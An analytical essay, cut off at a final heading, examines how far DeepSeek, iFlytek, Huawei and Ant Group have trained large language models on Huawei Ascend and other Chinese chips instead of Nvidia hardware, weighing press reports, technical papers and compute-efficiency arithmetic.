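
On the day V4 was released, Huawei announced that the model could run on its whole line of Ascend supernodes and that its chips had done some of the training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026), a Reuters story. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, also drawing on Reuters, reports a narrower claim, that Huawei's chips did part of the training of V4-Flash. The narrower claim is more informative because V4-Flash needed only about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training computation.

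Neither article includes the number of chips or the stage of training. Huawei benefits from the claim, but inventing a role in a partner's best-known model would have been risky. Ascend chips were therefore probably used in some of V4-Flash's training, and generating answers for reinforcement learning is one role that would fit the technical report. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips for V4.

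Two months earlier, however, on 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official had told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper, and the US has never allowed its sale to China. The official said the chips were at a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

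Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the US Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" without addressing the chips. The news site The Information had earlier reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips into China for its next model. Nvidia called such smuggling far-fetched in December 2025 but said it followed up every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

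Reuters described the official's statement as confirmation by the US government, but it came from one unnamed person on one side of the dispute, without documents. The official expected the model as early as the following week, but DeepSeek released V4 two months later. This only slightly weakens the case that the official knew the project well, since release dates often slip.

The V4 report names no chips, but that doesn't help to decide between the two explanations. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips, which would explain the omission. But even if DeepSeek had used only lawfully bought H800s, it would have had reason to leave them out, because naming them would have drawn attention to its dependence on Nvidia just as Huawei was celebrating the partnership.

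V4 multiplies some of the values used in attention in a 4-bit format. This would fit training on Blackwell chips, which can do it directly, unlike H800s. But the Ascend 950 can also do it directly, and a lab can simulate the format on older chips during training. DeepSeek may also have chosen the format only for inference. The evidence supports the view that DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips, but the Blackwell allegation remains unproven.

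In July 2026, posts circulated in China with a purported transcript of Liang speaking to investors. Chinese media reported that Liang had talked about relying on Nvidia chips for AI development. Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to Fortune (2026). People familiar with DeepSeek's fundraising said that Liang had suspended it partly out of frustration over reports of these remarks. This suggests that he did say something to investors that caused trouble, but it doesn't confirm the wording. Even an accurate remark about relying on Nvidia would not show which chips DeepSeek used for V4.

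### The reported plan for V5

On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published versions of its main low-level software for Huawei's Ascend chips, having already published versions for Nvidia chips. The release included TileLang, a language for writing operators, and libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. Huawei opened some of its programming interfaces and instructions to support the work. DeepSeek had needed much of this software to train on Nvidia chips, so the release removed one of the obstacles it had likely faced with Huawei's chips in 2025.

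*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan and Patel (2026), argues that Huawei supplies chips DeepSeek cannot get elsewhere, while DeepSeek makes them useful for leading models. Shan and Patel predicted that DeepSeek would probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software in 2028, or even 2027. The forecast covers all of DeepSeek's computing, not just training, so it could come true through inference alone.

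On 3 November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. The article, carried by Cailianshe (财联社), attributes this to several people in the supply chain and includes no comment from DeepSeek or Huawei. Such sources could know about orders for chips and servers, but they are less likely to know how DeepSeek intends to divide a training run between Ascend and Nvidia chips.

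Other outlets soon repeated the news. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) and TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) both credit STAR Market Daily, so they add no independent evidence. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training chip and 2027 as the date, but neither detail is in the text that 财联社 carried. The 950 is still the obvious candidate because its FP8 support would let DeepSeek keep its 8-bit training method.

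The plan is more credible than a similar one would have been in early 2025. DeepSeek now has more than a year of experience with Ascend, its own software for the chips and a Huawei processor that supports FP8. An outside group that included Huawei has also post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and this one could fail too. 财联社 wrote that success would show for the first time that a top Chinese model could complete pre-training on domestic chips. That would be a first only if Meituan's LongCat-2.0 doesn't count as a top model.

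Good confirmation of the plan would be a technical report in which DeepSeek states that it trained V5 on Ascend from random parameters and gives enough figures to calculate the MFU. A statement that DeepSeek had pre-trained V5 on Ascend would not fully confirm the plan, because DeepSeek could have started from V4's parameters, which it had probably trained largely on Nvidia chips. It built V3.1 in a similar way, by continuing to train an earlier version of V3.

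For example, suppose V5 needed as much pre-training computation as V4-Pro and DeepSeek used 5,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with a peak of about 900 TFLOPS in FP8. At an MFU of 30%, the run would take about 12 weeks. If DeepSeek reported the same duration with only 1,000 chips, the MFU would have to be 150%, which is impossible, so DeepSeek must have used other hardware too. A plausible MFU would not rule out unreported Nvidia chips, but V5's training would then be about as well documented as V3's.

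## iFlytek and Huawei: the first large models trained on Ascend

iFlytek, a speech-recognition and AI company in Hefei, began training large models on Ascend in 2023 with Huawei's help. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia chips when its training run on Ascend failed, but iFlytek could not easily do that. In 2025, Huawei's researchers published accounts of training their own Pangu models on Ascend.

### Why iFlytek moved early

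In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on its Entity List, alleging that the company had taken part in surveillance in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a listed company, including chips of any speed. In October 2022 the department extended the restrictions on iFlytek to advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Other Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 until October 2023, but Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell them to iFlytek. In its 2025 annual report (科大讯飞, *2025年年度报告*, 2026), iFlytek says that the US has listed it twice and that the listings pushed it towards technology it controls itself.

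iFlytek also had a commercial reason. It sells to schools, hospitals, courts and state-owned companies, many of which want domestic technology. The annual report puts its large-model contracts won by tender in 2025 at 2.3 billion yuan, more than the next five bidders combined. Training on Chinese chips helps to win such customers, so iFlytek benefits from advertising it.

### Feixing-1 and Spark V3.5

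In 2023 iFlytek and Huawei set up a joint team to train large models entirely on Chinese hardware and software. Huawei assigned several hundred people, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers worked on the project at iFlytek's headquarters, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026).

The team built Feixing-1, a cluster of 10,000 Ascend cards. 科大讯飞's *ESG Report 2024* (2025) dates it to 2023 and calls it the first fully domestic computing platform of that size. If the cards were 910Bs, the cluster had a peak of about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly 1.6 times that of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. At an MFU of 30%, it could have done the arithmetic of V3's pre-training in about 40 days, so raw speed was not the main obstacle. On a page about the cluster, Huawei lists the difficulties as low utilization and high fault rates in jobs spread over many servers.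 Huawei was promoting its storage systems as a remedy, but these problems are common in new clusters.

iFlytek calls its language models Spark. In early 2024 it launched Spark V3.5, which it described as trained completely on domestic computing power, as China Daily (2024) reported. 数智前线 calls V3.5 the first model on the scale of 100 billion parameters to be trained on a domestic cluster. The same article also states that iFlytek trained all its Spark models on Ascend, which is doubtful for the earliest ones. iFlytek released the first Spark in May 2023, the year its joint work with Huawei began, so it probably trained that version at least partly on other chips.

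### The X series and Feixing-2

Later Spark models followed the rest of the field into reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs.

| Model | Release | Size | Training chips, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark V3.5 | early 2024 | about 100 billion parameters or more | Ascend |
| Spark X1 | January 2025 | about a tenth the size of comparable models | Huawei chips |
| Spark X1.5 | November 2025 | 293 billion, 30 billion active | domestic |
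| Mid-size Spark model | April 2026 | 30 billion | domestic, apparently Ascend 910B |
| Spark X2.5 | September 2026 | 293 billion, 30 billion active | domestic |
| Spark X2.6 | October 2026 | 293 billion, 30 billion active | domestic |

iFlytek told China Daily that it had trained X1 fully on Huawei's chips. The size of X1.5 comes from Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model*, and 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) gives the same numbers for X2.5. iFlytek released X2.6, again the same size, only six weeks after X2.5. It almost certainly did not pre-train X2.6 from random parameters in that time, and all three models may share one base. The statement that iFlytek trained each version on domestic chips could therefore describe one large pre-training run and several smaller updates.

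iFlytek announced a second cluster, Feixing-2, in October 2024, with a planned size of 30,000 Ascend cards. Its first three phases were in full commercial use by June 2026, according to 数智前线. The article does not say how many cards these phases include. iFlytek intends the cluster for MoE models with around a trillion parameters, very long texts and reinforcement learning for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

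These newer methods were hard to run on the 910B. In April 2026, iFlytek reported that it had adapted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which processes each token using only selected parts of the earlier text, to the 910B and trained small and mid-size models with it. It planned to train its next flagship on the Ascend 950 and launch it at its developer festival in October. X2.6 launched at the festival, but the coverage mentions only domestic chips or Ascend in general, not the 950, so iFlytek may have met its target date without moving the training to the newer chip.

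### How far behind Nvidia

iFlytek has published several figures for its training efficiency on domestic chips. The columnist 唐辰同学 (2026), in *刘庆峰交出科大讯飞半张AI答卷*, reports that efficiency rose from 30% to 84% for reinforcement learning with long chains of reasoning, and from 30% to 93% for MoE training. Pandaily gives the starting point for reasoning as 25%. These percentages are not MFU. Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025) explains the 93% as a share of the efficiency that international competitors achieve.

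iFlytek does not appear to have named the comparison chip. An H800 at an MFU of 40% delivers about 400 TFLOPS, and 93% of that is about 370, which is above the 910B's peak of 320. If iFlytek used 910Bs, it must have compared them with a slower chip such as the A100, or compared the chips' utilization. Even so, the improvement suggests that iFlytek's first MoE and reinforcement-learning runs on Ascend got less than a third of the efficiency it considered normal.

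Training on very long texts and complex code had been about five times less efficient on domestic chips than on Nvidia's H200, according to IT之家's *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026). A gap that large is plausible for the 910B, because the H200 has about three times its peak speed and memory bandwidth and more than twice its memory. Long texts fill memory with intermediate results, so a lab using chips with less memory has to split each text among more of them, and the chips then spend more time exchanging data.

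For X2.6, iFlytek wrote software that assigns computing resources according to the length of each task. A fixed division that suits the longest texts is inefficient for short ones, because it splits them among more chips than they need. 澎湃新闻's *科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6及系列产品，推动全国产AI迈向规模化应用* (2026) reports that the change made training on very long texts about four times as efficient. Given the earlier fivefold gap, this would put the domestic chips at about 80% of an H200. But a 910B would need to run at nearly its peak speed to match 80% of an H200 working at an MFU of 40%, so either iFlytek used newer chips or the two figures describe different workloads.

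iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, put the cost in time. A major version that took others three months to train had often taken iFlytek a year, Liu said at the October launch, as quoted in 界面's *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (2026). Liu added that training was now four times as fast, and that X2.6 had taken two or three training attempts to get right. The admission about past delays is more credible than most of the company's figures, since it does not flatter iFlytek or Huawei. A vice-president, Wu Junhua, had also conceded in July that domestic computing was some distance behind the best foreign chips, according to 中金在线's *从自主可控底座到高价值场景，科大讯飞跑通AI价值飞轮* (2026).

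Adapting software also took time. 唐辰同学 writes that iFlytek needs three to six months to get each important new algorithm working on domestic cards. That would have taken up most or all of the four months between R1's release and DeepSeek's planned launch of R2. IT之家 links the 910B's memory limits to Spark's low profile in coding and agents, the most competitive areas of 2026.

### What outsiders can check about Spark

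iFlytek's annual report calls Spark the only mainstream Chinese general-purpose model trained entirely on domestic computing. The report carries some weight because iFlytek's directors are legally responsible for its accuracy. However, iFlytek defines "mainstream" as ranking in the top ten for app downloads or large-model tenders, which leaves out models that few people download or buy. iFlytek made the claim before Meituan released LongCat-2.0.

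iFlytek has been more specific about a smaller model. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), by iFlytek's Spark Audio team, lists the Huawei Ascend 910B and the BW1000, from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, as training hardware. The model connects a 0.65-billion-parameter audio encoder, which turns sound into a form a language model can use, to a 30-billion-parameter language model with 3 billion active parameters. iFlytek trained it on text and 13 million hours of audio.

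The team says it used domestic chips from the encoder's pre-training through the final post-training. But the first stage involving the language model only aligns it with the encoder, so the language model must already have been trained on text. The claim of end-to-end domestic training therefore does not clearly cover that earlier training, although iFlytek may have started from its own 30-billion-parameter model.

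iFlytek has also released the parameters of small models such as *Spark X2.5 4B Base*. Anyone can test their abilities or compare them with other models for signs of copying, but the parameters do not reveal which chips produced them. It is less clear whether the flagship is open. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) calls X2.6 open-source without qualification, while IT之家 applies the term only to the 4-billion-parameter version. For the large Spark models, iFlytek's word and Huawei's support are still the main evidence.

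### Huawei's Pangu Ultra models

Huawei's researchers published much more about their own models, including enough numbers for readers to check the calculations, though Huawei also sells the chips.

| | Pangu Ultra | Pangu Ultra MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | April 2025 | May 2025 |
| Parameters | 135 billion, all active | 718 billion, 39 billion active |
| Training tokens | 13.2 trillion | about 19 trillion for the version released later |
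| Ascend chips | 8,192 | about 6,000 |
| Reported MFU | just over 50% | 30% |

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model, one without experts. The rule for the size of a training run gives 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as DeepSeek's V3. The researchers trained it on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which hold 910Bs. At an MFU of 50% and a peak of 320 TFLOPS per chip, the run would take about 94 days, which is believable for a cluster of this size.

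A dense model suits the hardware because it mostly performs large, regular matrix multiplications. The researchers combined several steps of the attention calculation into one operator and overlapped other multiplications with the communication they required. Pangu Ultra MoE had a lower MFU mainly because of the extra traffic between experts.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the first working version reached an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The researchers raised this to 30% by reducing traffic between servers and using memory more carefully. They sent tokens to other servers in two stages, much as DeepSeek did on the H800. They also recomputed some intermediate results and moved others to the servers' ordinary memory.

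The 30% MFU depends on how one counts the computation. The final system processed 1.46 million tokens per second. With 39 billion active parameters and 6,000 chips at 320 TFLOPS each, the simple formula gives an MFU of about 18%. The formula omits part of the attention computation, which may account for the difference. Huawei's 30% may therefore not be comparable to another lab's MFU unless both count attention the same way.

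### Fitting the model to the chip

Training several models of this size just to find the fastest design would have cost too much, so Huawei's researchers used simulation:

1. They chose candidate designs with different numbers of layers and experts and different layer widths, along with ways of dividing each design among the chips.
2. For each candidate, software estimated how long the calculations and the communication would take on an Ascend cluster, and how far they could overlap.
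3. The researchers compared the predicted training speeds, chose a design, and then ran it on real chips to check the predictions.

The chosen design has 61 layers, and each token uses eight of the 256 experts in an expert layer. The layers are 7,680 numbers wide, a multiple of 16, because Ascend's matrix unit works on 16-by-16 blocks. The number of experts is a power of two so that the experts divide evenly among groups of chips. The simulation could predict only speed, so the researchers needed experiments with smaller models to judge how well a design would learn.

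Huawei could therefore change the model until it suited the Ascend chip, whereas DeepSeek had come to Ascend with methods built for the H800.

### Keeping the training stable

Pangu Ultra has 94 layers, and very deep models are prone to loss spikes. Each layer adds its output to a signal that passes through the whole model. If the outputs are too large, the signal and gradients can grow from layer to layer until an update damages the model.

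Most language models limit this by normalizing the input to each part of a layer, which means rescaling it to a standard size. Huawei's researchers also normalized the output before adding it to the signal. They set the initial scale of these outputs lower for models with more layers to keep the total under control. They call this method depth-scaled sandwich normalization. They also started training with unusually small random parameters. *Pangu Ultra* reports that the normalization eliminated loss spikes, and the researchers used the same approach for the MoE model.

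Both techniques could also help on Nvidia chips. Huawei dealt with instability by changing the model, as DeepSeek later did with V4. The smooth loss curve over 13.2 trillion tokens suggests that undetected calculation errors in the chips were too rare to disrupt the run.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

At the end of June 2025, Huawei released the weights of a smaller model, Pangu Pro MoE, which has 72 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes pre-training on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. The model divides its experts into equal groups and sends each token to the same number of experts in every group. If each group has its own set of chips, this spreads the work evenly across the sets.

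On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. It alleged that Huawei had derived it from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba, by "upcycling", in which developers copy parts of a trained dense model into the experts of a new one and continue training. The group's method had four steps:

1. Take the four main matrices used for attention in every layer of a model.
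2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread.
3. Arrange the results from the first layer to the last, which gives a curve for each type of matrix.
4. Calculate the correlation between the curves of two models, where 1 means that they have exactly the same shape.

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927. HonestAGI argued that the curves survive further training and therefore work as a fingerprint.

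Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed the model, denied the allegation the next day. According to Reuters, the lab said Pangu Pro MoE was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It acknowledged using some open-source code from others and said it had followed the licences. Some of the released files carried Alibaba's copyright notice, but developers often reuse code, so the notice does not show that Huawei copied the parameters.

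The correlation is suggestive but far from conclusive. The method reduces billions of parameters to a few short curves, and two models with similar designs and training methods could produce similar curves. In a reply on GitHub, the Pangu team applied the method to other pairs, including Baichuan2-13B, from the Chinese company Baichuan, and an older Qwen model, and reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87. If those models are independent, 0.927 is high but not extraordinary. A convincing test would need many pairs of models with known origins, to show how often the method wrongly flags independent models.

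If the allegation is true, Pangu Pro MoE inherited much of its ability from Alibaba's pre-training, presumably on Nvidia chips, and was not trained from scratch on Ascend. Its training would still show that Ascend chips can train an MoE model, because the chips do the same arithmetic at the same speed whatever the starting parameters. It would be weaker evidence that training on Ascend is stable, since training that continues from a finished model is less likely to break down than training from random parameters.

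HonestAGI's comparison did not cover Pangu Ultra, and copying Qwen2.5-14B would not account for that model's 94 layers. Soon afterwards, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu accused Huawei of more extensive copying, but gave no proof that outsiders could verify. The same author nevertheless wrote that the team had trained the final 135-billion-parameter model from scratch on Ascend.

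## Ant Group's Ling models and the claim of cheaper training

Ant Group, the Hangzhou company behind the payment app Alipay, reported in March 2025 that it could pre-train a large model about 20% more cheaply on slower chips than on fast ones. Bloomberg reported the same month that Ant had used Chinese chips to do it. Unlike iFlytek, Ant could also train on Nvidia chips, so it could compare the costs of the two. But it did not name the chips it compared.

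*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models. Ling-Lite has 16.8 billion parameters, 2.75 billion of them active, and Ling-Plus has 290 billion, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant pre-trained Ling-Plus on 9 trillion tokens. The rule for estimating the size of a training run gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as for DeepSeek's V3. In Ant's own tests, Ling-Plus came close to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, but the researchers acknowledged that it was weaker than V3.

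The researchers used slower chips because fast ones were scarce. Companies that run AI services also need their fastest chips to answer users at busy times, which leaves fewer for training.

### The five unnamed chips

*Every FLOP Counts* lists five kinds of accelerator under the letters A to E, starting with the easiest to obtain. The last two columns below, which are not in the paper, show each accelerator's hourly price divided by its peak speed, and its closest match among known chips.

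| Device | Peak (TFLOPS) | Memory | FP8 | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 1,000 TFLOPS | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 GB | no | 7 | 18.9 | Ascend 910B |
| B | 120 | 96 GB | no | 4.5 | 37.5 | unclear |
| C | 312 | 80 GB | no | 10 | 32.1 | Nvidia A100 |
| D | 989 | 80 GB | yes | 27.5 | 27.8 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 GB | yes | 5.64 | 38.4 | Nvidia H20 |

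The matches for C, D and E are fairly safe, but device A is less certain. Like the 910B, it lacks FP8, and it has the same memory, but its peak speed is higher than the 320 TFLOPS usually given for that chip. It could be a faster version of the 910B or a single die of the 910C, though the 910C was still new when Ant published the paper. Ant trained on A with the chip vendor's own version of Megatron, a training framework that Nvidia developed, which suggests that A is not an Nvidia chip.

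### Bloomberg's report and what "premium" means

The names of the Chinese suppliers come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in the Bloomberg story *Jack Ma-backed Ant touts AI breakthrough on Chinese chips* (Chen, 2025). They said Ant had trained MoE models on Chinese chips, including some from Huawei and from Ant's affiliate Alibaba, with results similar to those from Nvidia chips such as the H800. One of them said Ant still used Nvidia for AI development but relied mostly on alternatives for its latest models, including chips from AMD, an American company, and from Chinese suppliers. Ant declined to comment.

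Ant's paper does not name Huawei, Alibaba or AMD as a supplier of its training chips. It mentions the H100 and H800 only as examples of the high-performance chips that MoE training usually requires. Bloomberg's account fits the table for Huawei and Alibaba, since device A looks like a Huawei chip and device B could be one of Alibaba's. None of the five devices resembles AMD's MI300X, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, so the source may have been describing AMD chips that Ant used for other work.

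The phrase "without premium GPUs" in the paper's subtitle doesn't mean that Ant trained on Chinese chips. If "premium" refers to the H100 and H800, Nvidia's A100 and H20 also count as non-premium. The phrase also doesn't describe the whole run, because Ant pre-trained Ling-Plus on five hardware configurations, which the paper identifies as the devices in its table, including device D.

The researchers do not report how many tokens they processed on each device, so the run could have been mostly on A100s with a short period on Ascend, or the reverse. Chinese chips probably did a substantial part of Ling-Plus's pre-training and Nvidia chips the rest, given what Bloomberg's sources said and the fact that chip A was the easiest to get. iFlytek and Huawei make a stronger claim, that they trained their models entirely on domestic hardware.

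### Where the 20% saving comes from

Ant estimated that pre-training Ling-Plus on 1 trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on device D and 5.08 million on a "lower-specification hardware system", which it did not identify. The difference is 1.27 million yuan, or 20%. Over all 9 trillion tokens, the saving would be about 11.4 million yuan, roughly $1.6 million. Ant cannot have saved that much, because it did part of the training on D.

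Each estimate is presumably a number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price, so the table makes it possible to work backwards:

- On D, 6.35 million yuan at 27.5 yuan per hour buys about 231,000 chip-hours.
- On A, 5.08 million yuan at 7 yuan per hour buys about 726,000 chip-hours.

If the cheaper system used only device A, it took 3.1 times as many chip-hours as device D, at about a quarter of the price per hour. Training on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, which gives a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 21% on D and 18% on A.

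The same budget would also cover the run on other devices at a higher MFU, about 30% on C and 35% or 36% on B and E. Those rates are plausible, so the saving alone does not show that the cheaper system used Chinese chips. Device A is still the best candidate for the cheaper system because it is the only one that costs less than D for the same peak speed. Ant also chose A and D to compare Ling-Plus's test scores on different hardware.

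The result depends heavily on the prices, which the paper calls a "fair cost" without explaining how Ant arrived at them. The saving disappears if D costs 22 yuan per hour instead of 27.5, or if A costs 8.75 instead of 7. At the exchange rate Bloomberg used, Ant's price for D is about $3.80 per hour. At the $2 per hour DeepSeek assumed for the H800, training on 1 trillion tokens would cost about 3.3 million yuan on D, a third less than on Ant's cheaper system. A would have to cost less than 4.6 yuan per hour to be cheaper than D at that price.

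Ant's comparison also depends on how well it used the fast chips, and it used them rather inefficiently. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 at a rate of 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At Ant's price for D, that comes to 4.95 million yuan, slightly less than Ant's estimate for the slower chips, even though V3 has 28% more active parameters than Ling-Plus and so needs more arithmetic. DeepSeek saved time by training in FP8 and tuning its software closely to the H800.

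The estimate covers only computing, not the work of Ant's engineers, who had to adapt the training software to each new chip. The cost of that work could have used up much of the saving on a single model, but it would matter less for a company that planned to train many models on the same chips.

### Moving a run from one chip to another

To use whatever chips were available, Ant had to be able to stop a run on one cluster and continue it on another, which is a different problem from combining several makes of chip in one run. Ant's DLRover software let engineers start jobs the same way on different platforms, whether the jobs used Megatron, a chip vendor's version of Megatron, or Microsoft's DeepSpeed framework.

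The checkpoints and training data also had to move between sites. A checkpoint for a model of this size takes up several terabytes, and the data can consist of hundreds of millions of files. Ant wrote a program called Babel to copy them. In one test with 190 million files, Babel cut the time needed to list the files from more than six hours to about ten minutes by making many requests at once. Another program spread checkpoint writing over more machines, which halved the writing time in an MoE training job on 5,000 accelerators.

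Getting the same results from different chips was harder. Computers round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In BF16, a common 16-bit format for training, the next number after 256 is 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Chips usually keep long sums in 32 bits, which makes the errors much smaller, but operators for different chips split up their sums differently, so their results rarely match exactly.

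One such difference is harmless, but training repeats the calculations over many thousands of steps, and each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Zeng and colleagues warn that small differences can build up until the loss on one platform settles at a different level from the loss on another. Ant's engineers went through several rounds of checks:

1. Before moving the model, they compared the basic operators and the communication between chips on the two platforms. They allowed for small rounding differences and began large-scale training once the results agreed.
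2. The loss still behaved very differently after the move, so they extended the comparison to the training frameworks. They first brought matrix multiplications and other linear operations into full agreement.
3. They then compared larger parts of the model, including attention and the router, which chooses the experts for each token. They fixed differences in tensor parallelism and in the auxiliary loss, an extra term that helps to spread tokens evenly among experts. They also corrected errors in some communication operations. After this the forward pass matched.
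4. With the forward pass settled, they could trace the remaining differences to the backward pass, where they found errors in the gradients, particularly in the router.

Many of these faults came from software mistakes or differences in how the frameworks did a calculation, rather than from unavoidable rounding. They were hard to find because each looked negligible when tested separately. The engineers concluded that they had to remove every source of disagreement, because otherwise they could not tell which one was causing the problem. Deterministic operators, which always give identical results for the same input, make such faults easier to find.

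Ant published a record of how it repaired the loss curve on device A. After the repair, Ling-Plus got almost the same test scores on A and D, such as 82.3% and 82.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The largest gap was on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, where it scored 33.3% on A and 26.7% on D, or ten and eight correct answers out of 30. It is unclear how much of the training differed between the two versions, and they may have shared most of their pre-training. The similar scores are therefore good evidence that the software produced matching results on both devices, but weaker evidence that A could have completed the whole training run.

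### Loss spikes and slow machines

Ant also had loss spikes during training, which it attributed mostly to unlucky combinations of data and optimizer state, though faulty accelerators and underperforming servers could also cause them. Spikes that lasted only a few steps did little harm, but longer ones could lower the model's test scores almost to the level of guessing. They could also upset the balance between experts, and the imbalance then tended to get worse.

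When the software detected a serious spike, it discarded that update and saved the batch of text to retry later, mixed with other data. If the spike came back, the software lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, for the affected step. Ant tried to stop bad updates from reaching the parameters, whereas DeepSeek rolled V4 back after a spike.

Ant also changed the model. It normalized the weights of the final layer, which had become unstable during spikes, and added a penalty for very large values in the router. Early in training, it made the selection of experts partly random so that no expert became overloaded. With all these measures, the researchers saw no long spikes and no lasting rise in the loss while training their large model, but they still considered spikes difficult to eliminate completely.

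Ant adopted a method called EDiT to keep slow machines from delaying the others. Each group of chips makes several updates on its own before the groups combine their changes. The groups can synchronize at fixed time intervals instead of after a fixed number of steps, so faster machines get more done. EDiT leaves out a group's changes if they look abnormal, which protects the model from some loss spikes.

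*Every FLOP Counts* describes Ant's headline figure for EDiT in two inconsistent ways. The introduction gives it as a reduction in training time of up to 66.1%, but the detailed account gives 66.1% as the increase in speed under ideal conditions. A 66.1% increase in speed would shorten training by only about 40%.

### Ling-1T and the return to fast Nvidia chips

In October 2025 Ant Group (2025) announced Ling-1T. Its technical report, *Every Activation Boosted* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more specific about hardware than the March paper. The report describes three models in the Ling 2.0 series. The smallest has 16 billion parameters, Ling-flash-2.0 has 103 billion, and Ling-1T has 1 trillion, of which 51 billion are active. Ant pre-trained the series on 20 trillion tokens, so Ling-1T took about 6.1 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as V3.

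The report names Nvidia's Hopper generation as the standard hardware. Ant measured Ling-1T's initial training speed on 2,016 Hopper chips, at an MFU of 16.9%, and raised this to 31.4% in four steps:

| Change | MFU afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, already in FP8 | 16.9% |
| Dividing the layers more evenly among pipeline stages | 23.8% |
| Faster exchange of tokens between chips in a server | 27.1% |
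| Combining several calculations into one operator | 29.4% |
| Recomputing fewer intermediate results | 31.4% |

Hopper includes both the fast H800 and the much slower H20, and the report does not specify which Ant used. The training time makes the H800 more likely. With 2,016 H800s at an MFU of 31.4%, measured against their 16-bit peak, pre-training Ling-1T would take just under four months. The same number of H20s would need at least a year. Ant could have used a larger cluster for the main run, but it would have needed several times as many H20s as H800s to finish in the same time.

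Ant's use of FP8 also suggests that it trained on Nvidia chips. It trained all three models in FP8, and of the five devices in the March table, only D and E support FP8. Both match Nvidia chips. Ant therefore probably went back to the kind of GPU it had tried to do without in the March paper for its largest model of 2025. This does not contradict Bloomberg's report that Ant relied mostly on alternatives, because that report was about the models of early 2025.

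Ant had not given up other hardware entirely. *Every Activation Boosted* mentions an occasional need to train on non-Hopper chips. It does not name them, and they could include Nvidia's A100. In a comparison using Ling-flash-2.0, the difference in loss between Hopper and the other chips fluctuated around zero and averaged no more than about 0.001, which Ant considered too small to affect training. However, the engineers started the test from a partly trained model and did not load the optimizer's saved state. The test therefore shows that training can continue on the other chips, not that Ant pre-trained a model on them from random parameters.

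Ant has since moved on to the Ling 3 series. Ling-3.0-flash has 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to the model card for its finance version, Ant Group's *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*. At the end of September 2026, Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash, which has 560 billion parameters, about 25 billion of them active, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026). Ling-3.2-flash followed on 5 November. It has the same number of parameters and can process images and video.

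TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) does not mention training chips. Ant probably built 3.2 on the pre-training it had done for 3.1, because the two models are the same size and appeared only five weeks apart. With 25 billion active parameters, they need slightly less arithmetic per token than Ling-Plus. Ant could therefore have trained them on slower chips, but their size is not enough to tell whether it did.

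## Training one model across different makes of chip

Ant stopped training runs on one kind of chip and continued them on another. It is harder to train one model simultaneously on different makes of chip, such as Nvidia and Huawei chips or chips from several Chinese companies. Researchers have tested this on as many as 2,432 chips, but no lab has said it trained a leading model this way.

### Combining leftover stocks

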